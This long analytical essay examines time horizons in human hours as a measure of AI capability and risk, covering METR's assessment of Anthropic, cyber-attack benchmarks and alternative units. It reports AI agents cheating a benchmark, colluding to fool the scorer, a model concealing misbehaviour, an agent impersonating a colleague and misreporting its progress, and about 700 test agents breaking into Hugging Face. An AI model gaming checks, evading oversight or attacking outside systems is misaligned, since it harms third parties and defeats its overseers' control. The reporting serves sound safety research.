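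An evaluator needs little more than access to a model to test it, before release, on tasks that take people two to eight hours. But the test can't show what happens when a company runs thousands of copies alongside its researchers. AI might speed up research a great deal by doing many short jobs, or it might do long software tasks well without helping much with the decisions that slow research down.

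Anthropic can use the rule about pace to detect that combined effect, whatever the length of the tasks. But it needs several models to see that the pace of progress has doubled, and by then the faster research is already under way. It can also act on an expected doubling, but that relies on a forecast. Either way, it has to measure progress on a scale where equal steps mean equal gains, which is hard to establish for any capability index.

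The rule also excludes some cases in which AI makes a large difference. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the measured rate hasn't changed. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this wouldn't cross the threshold. It reasoned that progress might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect AI improving itself faster and faster.

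This rule would also not detect a model that could copy itself onto stolen computers but couldn't help with research. The 2026 policy has a separate category for misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, but that category has no threshold in hours either.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, judged the pace of progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

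The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

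*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR was much less confident in its guess that AI caused most of the current acceleration, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Unreleased models were important to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders can't repeat this assessment, although they can measure a public model's time horizon.

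Readers can't check most of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence shows some acceleration is likely. Confidence that it is close to twofold depends more on trusting METR's judgement.

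It also isn't clear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

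The data can't show whether the threshold of two has been crossed, because the estimate is 1.9 and its interval extends well to either side of two. Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself mean that a catastrophe was likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treated as an early warning.

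### Hours in law

The best-known laws on advanced AI don't set a threshold in human hours. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A less prominent law or official code could use hours.

Hours could also gain some legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define their own levels of risk. A company could define one of these thresholds or levels by how long the tasks its models can complete would take a human.

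## Do longer tasks carry more danger?

A company that wrote human hours into its safety framework would be assuming that longer tasks are more dangerous, because very large harms seem to take sustained work. Building a criminal organisation means recruiting people, moving money and recovering from setbacks for months. An intruder in a company's network has to learn its layout and gain access to one system after another. Automating AI research would involve projects that last for weeks. An AI that usually fails at tasks of more than an hour can't do any of this alone, however good it is at the individual steps.

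The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that length was once a real limit. It built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to conquer, and estimates that an expert would need 14 hours. When AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the best single run got through 22 steps, or about six hours of expert work. By May 2026 a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

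A time horizon could be a useful warning even if length isn't what makes a task dangerous. Models that can do longer tasks are usually more capable in general, so they are probably better at short harmful tasks too.

### Horizons on security tasks

Hacking is one of the easier kinds of dangerous work to measure on METR's scale, because security competitions already provide tasks, automatic scoring and human completion times. In a "capture the flag" contest, teams break into specially built systems to find a hidden string of text.

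Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used a March 2025 contest with more than 8,000 human teams. The best AI agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and finished in the top 10%. Petrov and Volkov calculated a 50% horizon of about one hour, measured by the time the median participant took between opening a challenge and submitting the answer.

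Another analysis from 2025 found a horizon of only six minutes, partly because it based many of its times on the fastest teams. Petrov and Volkov also tried using only the better teams' times, and their result stayed within the same order of magnitude, so the choice of tasks and models probably explains some of the gap.

| Measurement | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes |
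| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 | 50% | about 1 hour |
| Lyptus Research, 2026, 2 million tokens per task | 50% | about 3 hours |
| Lyptus Research, 2026, 10 million tokens per task | 50% | 10.5 hours |
| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | too long to measure reliably |

The Lyptus figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two Lyptus rows show how much a horizon depends on how many tokens of text a model may process, a limit that an attacker can set higher than the evaluator did. Raising it from two million to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is about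 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the Lyptus rate.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that its 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the eight months it had estimated three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't say how far above, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of eight hours or more. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks in the suite, and few of the longest ones.

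*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that, as in other fields, cybersecurity challenges that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for agents, and vice versa.

### Short actions and long ones

How much harm a task does depends on what the task is. In a few seconds, an agent with the right permissions could delete the only copy of a company's records or publish its customers' private data, and nobody could undo the damage. Most long tasks are harmless. For example, one of METR's eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies.

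A short time horizon offers protection when an AI starts with no access, because the AI would have to break into the network before deleting anything, and that may be a 14-hour job. It doesn't offer this protection when a company has already given its agent the passwords. Agents need access to do useful work, so a short horizon will offer less protection as companies rely on them more.

### How often an attack has to work

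Evaluators usually publish horizons for 50% or 80% success, but the success rate that matters depends on the threat. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists considerations on both sides, including that attackers need to succeed only once and that they have to get through every layer of defence.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of breaking into a system each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers because they can keep trying after many failures.

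Suppose an AI is secretly working against the company that runs it, and a single mistake would expose it. If the scheme has 50 steps and each goes right 98% of the time, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance, the AI would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

These two threats correspond to very different points on the same success curve. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's typical curve gives these task lengths:

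| What the threat requires | Success rate needed | Task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One success in many attempts | 10% | about 500 hours |
| An even chance in a single attempt | 50% | 40 hours |
| Almost no failures | 98% | about 27 minutes |

The longest of these horizons is more than 1,000 times the shortest, even though all of them are for the same AI. Neither the longest nor the shortest is reliable. One METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

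Repeated attempts on one system help less in practice than the 88% figure implies, because an AI that fails against a system once tends to fail against it again. Suppose half of all systems are immune to the AI and it has a 20% chance per attempt against each of the others. Its average chance is still 10%, but 20 attempts on one system now succeed at least once only 49% of the time. This lowers the risk to a particular hospital, but not the risk from a criminal who will rob anyone, because 20 attempts on 20 different systems still have about an 88% chance of at least one success.

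Defenders can also prevent retries by locking an attacker out after the first failed attempt. The same AI with the same horizon is therefore more dangerous to a company that ignores its alarms.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

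OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents given one of these started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some of these agents discovered they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated this way.

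Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject an improperly obtained answer, so they began large joint projects to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

On 10 July an agent looking for clues found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

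Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The intrusion was serious, but much less severe than the catastrophes that METR's safety arguments are about.

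### What one agent's horizon would have predicted

Eleven days before the experiments began, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The other 95% or so ran on an unreleased research model that the evaluation didn't cover.

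If a time horizon of 11.3 hours was about right for both models, and for hacking as well as ordinary software work, METR's typical curve would give a single agent about a 45% chance of completing a 14-hour task such as AISI's simulated network attack. From that, people could have correctly predicted that one agent might manage a substantial intrusion, but not that agents would attack an outside company during a test, or that 700 of them would do it together.

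The number of agents matters most when they can communicate. Imagine an attack with five stages, where each agent has one try at each stage and a 10% chance of getting through it:

| Attackers | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 agents that can't communicate | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 20 agents that share every breakthrough | about 52% |

A lone agent has to succeed at five stages in a row, but in a group that shares its discoveries, only one agent has to succeed at each stage before all 20 can start on the next. The example exaggerates the benefit, since copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. But the attack on Hugging Face went somewhat like this. One agent found the credentials and later a way to read files on a server. Another repeated the trick and posted it for the others, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were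 doing to build on it. A third then ran its own code on the company's servers.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. Other agents recruited volunteers for this, preferring those with little of their budget left. But the investigators' examples come from the agents' projects to cheat the scorer, not from the break-in, and they couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

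METR could try to measure the horizon of a whole group instead of a single agent. To apply the result, it would have to know how many agents a company would run and whether they could communicate. OpenAI itself had expected these agents to be isolated.

### Less time to respond

A time horizon is expressed in human hours, but defenders need to know how much time elapses during an attack. Suppose an attack takes a person 40 hours of work. Someone working eight hours a day finishes it in five days, while an agent that is five times as fast and never stops finishes in eight hours. A security team that needs 12 hours to notice and respond would catch the person on the first or second day but would be too late to stop the agent.

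Agents' speed advantage seems to have grown. At a smaller contest that Petrov and Volkov ran in March 2025, the best human teams kept up with the AI agents, which they attributed to years of experience with similar problems. In the study of competitions from February 2026, advanced agents beat most human teams in about a fifth of the cumulative running time.

At Hugging Face, an agent first read files from a server at about 04:40 on Saturday 11 July. Agents were running their own code there by about 16:00, and by early Sunday they had spread through much more of the company's infrastructure. Nobody has timed people on the same attack, so it isn't clear how long it would take them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

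Attackers were getting faster before agents could do much of the work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks showing that the average time attackers took to steal data fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024. Autonomous AI can't explain most of that fall, but defenders already had little time to respond when agents arrived.

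Defenders can also use AI to save time. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis helped the company understand what had happened, but only after the attacking agents had been inside its systems.

### Willingness, access and safeguards

A horizon measures what a model can do, not whether it will attempt something harmful. METR counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring honest work. But this means that a model that cheats more often gets a shorter horizon and looks safer, even though a willingness to break rules is part of the autonomy risk. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would also have counted as failures, since many had tasks they could not complete.

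METR had noted in its June evaluation that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported cases of the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it thought worse tendencies would probably be caught too. It concentrated on testing capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. The July attack doesn't refute that judgement about catastrophic risk, but the best clues to what happened were in METR's remarks on behaviour rather than in its time horizons.

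The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the attack, METR called on AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Companies could not learn either of these from a measurement in hours.

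The agents also needed an opportunity. On 4 July, an earlier group had broken OpenAI's internal service by sending it too many requests. OpenAI investigated, replaced the service with a fresh copy and erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within about a day agents were communicating again.

The danger also depended on safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could test how well the agents could hack. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model's cybersecurity capability as High, and the company added safeguards to the version it released in July. The test version had the same underlying abilities, but without the filters it was much more dangerous.

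Filters can also get in defenders' way. When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Attackers can also use it to avoid a company's safeguards, and they would lose fewer than two doublings of horizon by doing so. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on security tasks. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that lag would make its horizon about 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter than theirs.

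### From tests to real harm

Security tests leave out much of what protects real organisations. In AISI's simulated networks, the agent starts with access and nobody is defending the network. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against real defended systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone ignore how much AI may be helping defenders.

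Some evidence suggests that better test results mean more ability outside tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious software flaws than their 2025 baseline. The surge began when the model became available to companies securing their software, but Epoch AI warns that much of it could come from higher spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found only one minor flaw. Defenders also found most of the reported flaws, so the surge may have prevented attacks as well as enabled them.

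Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests too easy to separate the models. The lack of a catastrophe is still useful evidence against any claim that a certain score leads directly to disaster. It is weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, since a catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one and a target that can't stop it.

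RAND's findings suggest that longer horizons can also increase the number of possible attackers, even if the attacks are no worse. In its earlier research, most novices and technical users failed the harder security challenges, even with eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. An attacker needs skill to do the parts of an attack that a model can't, so anyone willing to start an attack can use a model that does all of it.

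Estimating harm from a horizon requires adding everything the horizon leaves out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) attempts this by combining what a model can do with how it tends to behave and the conditions in which people use it. The researchers applied their method to nine kinds of cyber risk and call the results tentative. The estimates came from human experts and, as an experiment, from language models playing the part of experts.

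## Would counting steps or tokens be better?

An evaluator could measure how long a chain of actions an AI can manage by counting the actions. Steps describe what the agent itself does, and the software that runs an agent already logs every command and click, so nobody has to find and pay experts. Counting steps also fits the usual explanation of why long tasks are harder, which is that every extra step is another chance to fail.

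### What is one step?

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of "sequential decisions, actions, or environment interactions" it requires. These three counts can differ greatly for the same task. For example, an agent might make one decision to reorganise a folder, then write a script that moves 40 files in a single interaction with the computer.

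The software around the model also affects the step count. Browser Use, a tool that lets models control a web browser, can bundle up to four basic actions into one step. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle the individual parts of an interface, therefore calls its comparison of Browser Use steps with human steps optimistic. On the long desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the best results for a given number of turns also came from batching actions, and taking more turns did not lead to more completed tasks. A developer could therefore halve an agent's step count by changing its software, without making the agent any better at the work.

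### Steps required and steps taken

Even with an agreed definition of a step, a log shows how many steps a run took, which can be far more than the task required. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call these two counts the realised horizon and the required horizon, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

Those two figures are only an illustration, but measured runs show the same problem. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software tasks, compared the steps that people and agents took:

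| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 steps | 41.4 steps |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | about 11 | about 50 |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | about 18 | about 87 |

The two agents had the same tasks and similar success rates, but Claude's work was about 1.7 times as long as that of OpenAI's agent when measured by the steps in their logs.

Failure also makes runs longer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that three web agents took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-up windows. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs in full and look for the error that led to each failure. The error typically came 18% of the way through, so most of the steps in a failed run came after it. A measure based on steps taken would count these steps as extra length.

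Required steps are the better measure of a task, but somebody has to work them out. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) did this by hand for all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, recording and cross-checking the most efficient route through each one. This takes the human labour that counting steps was supposed to avoid. The best route for a person with a mouse may also not be the best one for an agent that can write a script. Unsolved problems are as hard to rate in steps as in hours, because nobody can write down the shortest route to a result that nobody has reached.

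### Actions that change something

Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which the number of steps was almost irrelevant. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

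The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions. Only two of them, the renaming and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that these two are the actions that matter.

For autonomy risk, this seems right. An agent that reads a thousand files and changes nothing has usually done less damage than one that makes 20 changes in 20 steps. Consequential actions are also the natural places for a safeguard, because a company can't have a person approve 98 actions per task but might manage two. Human completion time wouldn't capture the distinction, because a task's rating in minutes is the same whether or not the agent renames somebody's account along the way.

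A count of consequential actions would have to include disclosing information as well as changing things, because copying a customer database can do serious harm even though it leaves the database unchanged. The count would also treat a misdirected message and an irreversible deletion as equal. And it depends on the agent's permissions, since an agent that can only read files will make no changes, however capable it is. Counting consequential actions can therefore help judge a particular deployment, but it can't replace a measure of what a model is able to do.

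There is also little data to test the idea on. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents never touched a shared or outside system. The run with the renamed account came from a different collection.

### Security exercises scored by steps

Steps work better when the evaluator defines them in advance. AISI does this in The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Each step is a stage of the attack that may take an agent many commands, so bundling commands together doesn't change the score.

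The step count is also more stable than the estimate of human time. AISI has estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack in one publication and about 20 in others, but the number of steps has stayed at 32.

AISI's published results include these:

| Exercise | Model | Complete solutions | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 of 32 steps |
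| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

The average progress figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Until then every model had failed The Last Ones, so they would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. The step scores showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. That is a useful warning for people preparing defences, because a model that reliably gets halfway may be only one or two releases from finishing.

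Counting steps also shows how far failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across ten attempts, 96 of them in its three complete solutions. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Mythos Preview's advantage came mostly from the three attempts it finished.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The scores can't show whether it stalled because it lacked a security skill needed for the next step or because it was losing track of a long plan. The difference matters for risk because a human accomplice could supply a missing skill fairly easily.

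The steps aren't equally long either. On AISI's 14-hour estimate, the first 22 steps take an expert about six hours, an average of 16 minutes each, while the last ten average about 48 minutes. A run that stops after step 22 has completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in expert time. The designers could also have divided the same attack into 20 steps or 60. AISI still uses human times to track its trend in shorter security tasks because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

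A list of steps also depends on the designers knowing the route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. A model that finds its own way through can skip stages the designers expected, or do useful work that isn't on the list. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and had expected it to last much longer. A measure of partial progress would have been most useful where results jumped from no attempts solved to every attempt solved.

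The models had some advantages that an attacker might not. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was responding to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Measuring length in tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. Models that reason before answering also produce reasoning tokens, which make up the text of that reasoning. Tokens are much smaller than steps, and a computer can count them without anybody deciding where one action ends and the next begins. An evaluator could express a model's horizon as the number of tokens needed for the longest tasks it completes, instead of the hours a person would need.

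The two kinds of horizon are related. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 security tasks. That number rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

On those figures, a horizon measured in tokens would grow much like METR's, only a little more slowly. If the horizon in human hours doubles every 3.6 months, the number of tokens needed for tasks at the horizon would double every 3.6 to 5.1 months.

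But the conversion is very rough. AISI reports a lot of variation around the trend and has tested it only on software and security. Its rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, which doesn't fit its own formula. Even with a power of 1, the formula implies that an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many.

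### What a token count depends on

A token count depends heavily on what the evaluator includes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An agent often rereads the record of its work at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 100 turns produce 100,000 tokens of text, but the agent reads about five million. Replacing old turns with a short summary, as the paper's set-up did when the record grew too long, can cut the total sharply.

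The count also depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four of six benchmarks. If an old model uses 40 million tokens for a task and a better, newer one uses 20 million, the task counts as half as long for the better model, although its length in human hours is the same for both. Evaluators could avoid this by rating every task with one reference model, but then they would have no rating for tasks that model can't do.

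A large number of tokens also doesn't mean that the work was hard. Wang and colleagues mention a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, where the decisions are simple but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a far more difficult job, used 73.1 million, less than four times as many. Extra tokens don't always help much, either. Raising the limit from one million to ten million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but raising it from 16,000 to ten million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

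Token limits are more useful as a condition to report with a time horizon than as a replacement for it. On AISI's security tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best 80% horizon from about two hours to 14. The trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model that has only run out of tokens can look safely short of a dangerous horizon. Evaluators also don't share a standard limit. In similar tests of hacking ability, AISI limited tokens while the security company Irregular limited turns.

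### The shortage of human times

The best practical argument for another unit is that most benchmarks, as published, can't be put on METR's scale. Chen and colleagues checked the papers behind about 15 well-known agent benchmarks and found that only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, gave clear human completion times for each difficulty level. The paper for SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software repairs, says only that its tasks take hours to days. Token counts would be easy to add to all these benchmarks, because any evaluator who runs an agent can record them. But using token counts to estimate the missing human times would repeat the weakness of the BRIDGE method, because a task that is slow for people but easy for AI would be rated as short.

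A person's work on a task also can't be measured in tokens, so a horizon in tokens can't show whether an agent needs more or less effort than a professional. METR (2026) points out that this comparison requires measuring both kinds of effort in a common unit, such as dollars.

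## Would cost or economic value be better?

A professional's day and an agent's computing time both have a price, so they can be compared in dollars. But every task has three dollar amounts that people often confuse. The human cost is what an employer would pay people to do the task. The AI cost is what somebody pays for the computing an AI uses on it. The economic value is what the finished work is worth to whoever wants it.

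Suppose an online shop has a flaw in its payment system. A contractor could repair it in ten hours at $150 an hour, so the human cost is $1,500. An agent might do the job with $45 of computing. If the repair stops a thief from stealing $1 million, it is worth up to that much to the shop. Repairing the same flaw in a system that nobody uses would cost just as much but be worth almost nothing.

Human cost is closest to METR's unit, since it is hours multiplied by pay. A ten-hour task costs $500 at $50 an hour and $3,500 at $350 an hour, so one task can cost seven times as much as another that takes the same human time.

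Cost also adds up across separate problems, unlike task length. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, but at $150 an hour they would cost $150,000. A horizon measured in dollars would need a similar rule against adding up separate problems, or an AI could reach a very high figure by doing a lot of easy work.

### Are better-paid tasks harder for AI?

Costlier tasks seem to be a little harder for agents. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on them than on cheaper tasks of the same length, but that doubling times are similar.

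If two tasks take people equally long but one costs more in wages, that task must need better-paid people. Pay partly reflects expertise. METR tries to keep expertise out of its human times by counting only skilled people's successes, so measuring cost would bring some of it back in.

To see what is at stake in the choice of unit, we can add pay to METR's success curve:

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(*t*) − γ · log₂(*w*)

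Here *t* is the human time, *w* is the hourly pay, and γ is how much the log-odds fall each time the pay doubles. If γ is zero, pay makes no difference and hours are the right unit. If γ equals β, doubling the pay lowers the AI's chances as much as doubling the hours. The last two terms then combine into β · log₂(*t* × *w*), and since *t* × *w* is the human cost, dollars are the right unit.

Suppose an AI has an even chance on a ten-hour task at $50 an hour, and β is 0.6, as on METR's typical curve. Its chance on a ten-hour task at $350 an hour depends on γ:

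| Effect of pay (γ) | Chance on the $350-an-hour task |
|---|---|
| 0 (hours are the right unit) | 50% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.6 (dollars are the right unit) | 16% |

The modest effect METR found suggests that γ is above zero but well below β. If so, hours are the better single unit, and pay is a useful correction. Forecasters who only want the trend would lose little by ignoring pay, because the doubling times are similar.

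### What freelance prices measure

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, published in 2025, offered a more direct test of price. It contains more than 1,400 real freelance software jobs, for which clients paid between $50 and $32,000. OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with success. This is unexpected because higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours, and longer jobs should fail more often. On METR's typical curve, an AI that succeeds at 50% of jobs of one length would succeed at only 5% of jobs 32 times as long. A main author on METR's original paper, who had expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours, wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

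Part of the reason may be that a market price depends on much more than difficulty. A client pays more when the job is urgent, when few people know the software, or when nobody accepted the job at a lower price. Imagine two bugs that each take three hours to fix and might be equally hard for an AI. A shop owner might offer $1,000 to fix the one that stops customers from paying in the week before Christmas, but only $100 to fix the one that puts a logo in the wrong place.

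The benchmark's design may also have mattered. In about half of the jobs, the AI picks the best of several freelancers' proposals instead of writing code. Choosing a proposal for a $5,000 job may be no harder than choosing one for a $500 job.

It's also possible that price did track hours but hours didn't predict success on the SWE-Lancer jobs, which would be worse for METR. Mertens and colleagues found something similar in their survey of ordinary work, where success barely fell with task length. Timing people on a sample of the SWE-Lancer jobs would help show which explanation is right.

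The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) uses paid work without treating its price as a measure of difficulty. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

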